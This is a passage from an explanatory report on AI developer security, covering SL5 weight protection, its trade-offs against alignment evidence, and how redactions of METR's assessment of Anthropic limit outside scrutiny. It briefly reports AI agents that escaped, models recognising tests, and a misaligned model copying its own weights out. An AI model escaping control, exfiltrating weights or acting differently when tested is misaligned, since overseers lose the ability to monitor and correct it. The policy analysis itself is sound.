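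This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, its reasoning is worrying for the longer term, because limited ability stops being reassuring as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A company could reach SL5 and still be unable to show that its model is safe.

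Nobody knows how long the alignment evidence will take, which is a reason to speed up security even though alignment may take longer. Suppose deployment must wait for both, security will be 18 months late, and the alignment evidence is equally likely to be 6, 12, 24 or 30 months late. The average wait is 22.5 months. If research makes security only six months late, the average wait falls to 18 months. Getting security a year sooner therefore saves four and a half months on average, all of it in the two cases where the alignment evidence would have been ready before security.

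Security and safety work also overlap. Anthropic counts weight security among the measures that could block harm from a misaligned model, because a model cannot copy itself to outside computers without sending its weights out of the network. But strict security can slow the safety research that would supply the missing evidence.

Karnofsky worries that protecting model weights distracted Anthropic from duller security work, and he takes some responsibility for having emphasised weight security in the past. He still considers it extremely important. But he now has a better sense of how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers, and is no longer sure that weights should come first. He makes a partial exception for limits on outgoing data, which he considers a fairly good bet.

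The incidents of 2026 support him. OpenAI's escaped agents, Hacktron's researchers and the contractors who reached Mythos Preview took no weights, and ordinary security work could have prevented much of what they did. That work would also help protect the weights, so it would be sensible for most of the security staff to make the ordinary repairs now while a smaller group plans the chips and buildings.

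### Security as a reason to go further

If-then commitments allow a developer to proceed once its safeguards are ready, so better security will sometimes lead developers to build more powerful models. This is harmless if the safeguards cover all the serious risks, but security against theft covers only some of them.

Suppose a model carries a 6 percent risk of a disastrous theft and a 4 percent risk of a disaster from misalignment, for a total of 10 percent. Better security cuts the risk of theft to 1 percent. If the developer takes this as permission to train a stronger model with a 9 percent risk from misalignment, the total is 10 percent again.

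There is little direct evidence that better security leads developers to build models they would otherwise have held back, and no public case clearly shows a company doing so. Anthropic continued without the security it recommends for automated research, which suggests that missing security was not much of a restraint. If so, supplying the security would not remove much restraint.

The danger may be greater with SL5. If a company used its best model only internally and believed its network was safe from every government, it might feel free to run the model on a scale it would otherwise consider reckless. Other countries would also find this harder to detect.

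### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

There is much better evidence that secrecy hinders outside scrutiny. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to a great deal of private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

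A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it could not give the missing information even to the committee. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing. The assessment had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Members of Parliament may have to decide whether to regulate such a company without being able to check either finding.

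Redactions can also make a company sound more certain than it is. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Private examples of Anthropic's monitoring also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

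These redactions protected research methods and commercial secrets rather than model weights. A developer can protect its weights with strict hardware limits and still publish its test results, its incidents and its reasons for thinking a model is safe. It is harder to be open while protecting research methods, because evidence of how fast a company is progressing may also reveal how it does so. Compartmentalisation could also hinder scrutiny inside the company, since fewer employees would know enough to notice a problem and object.

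One remedy is to use trusted outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, one of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay is that evaluators should work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Under the draft SL5 standard, these evaluators would need the same background checks and escorts as staff, so a developer would have to plan for them when designing its secure areas. They could confirm a company's progress and safeguards to a government without revealing its methods. If two rival countries trusted the same evaluators, which would be hard to achieve, the evaluators could also reduce each country's fear of the other's secret models.

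Cotra thinks such roles are valuable but worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything settled to audit. There are no established methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to disprove. She argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they cannot examine. If an evaluator sees everything but publishes only a conclusion, that conclusion can help a government decide about one company, but other researchers cannot use it to check or improve the method.
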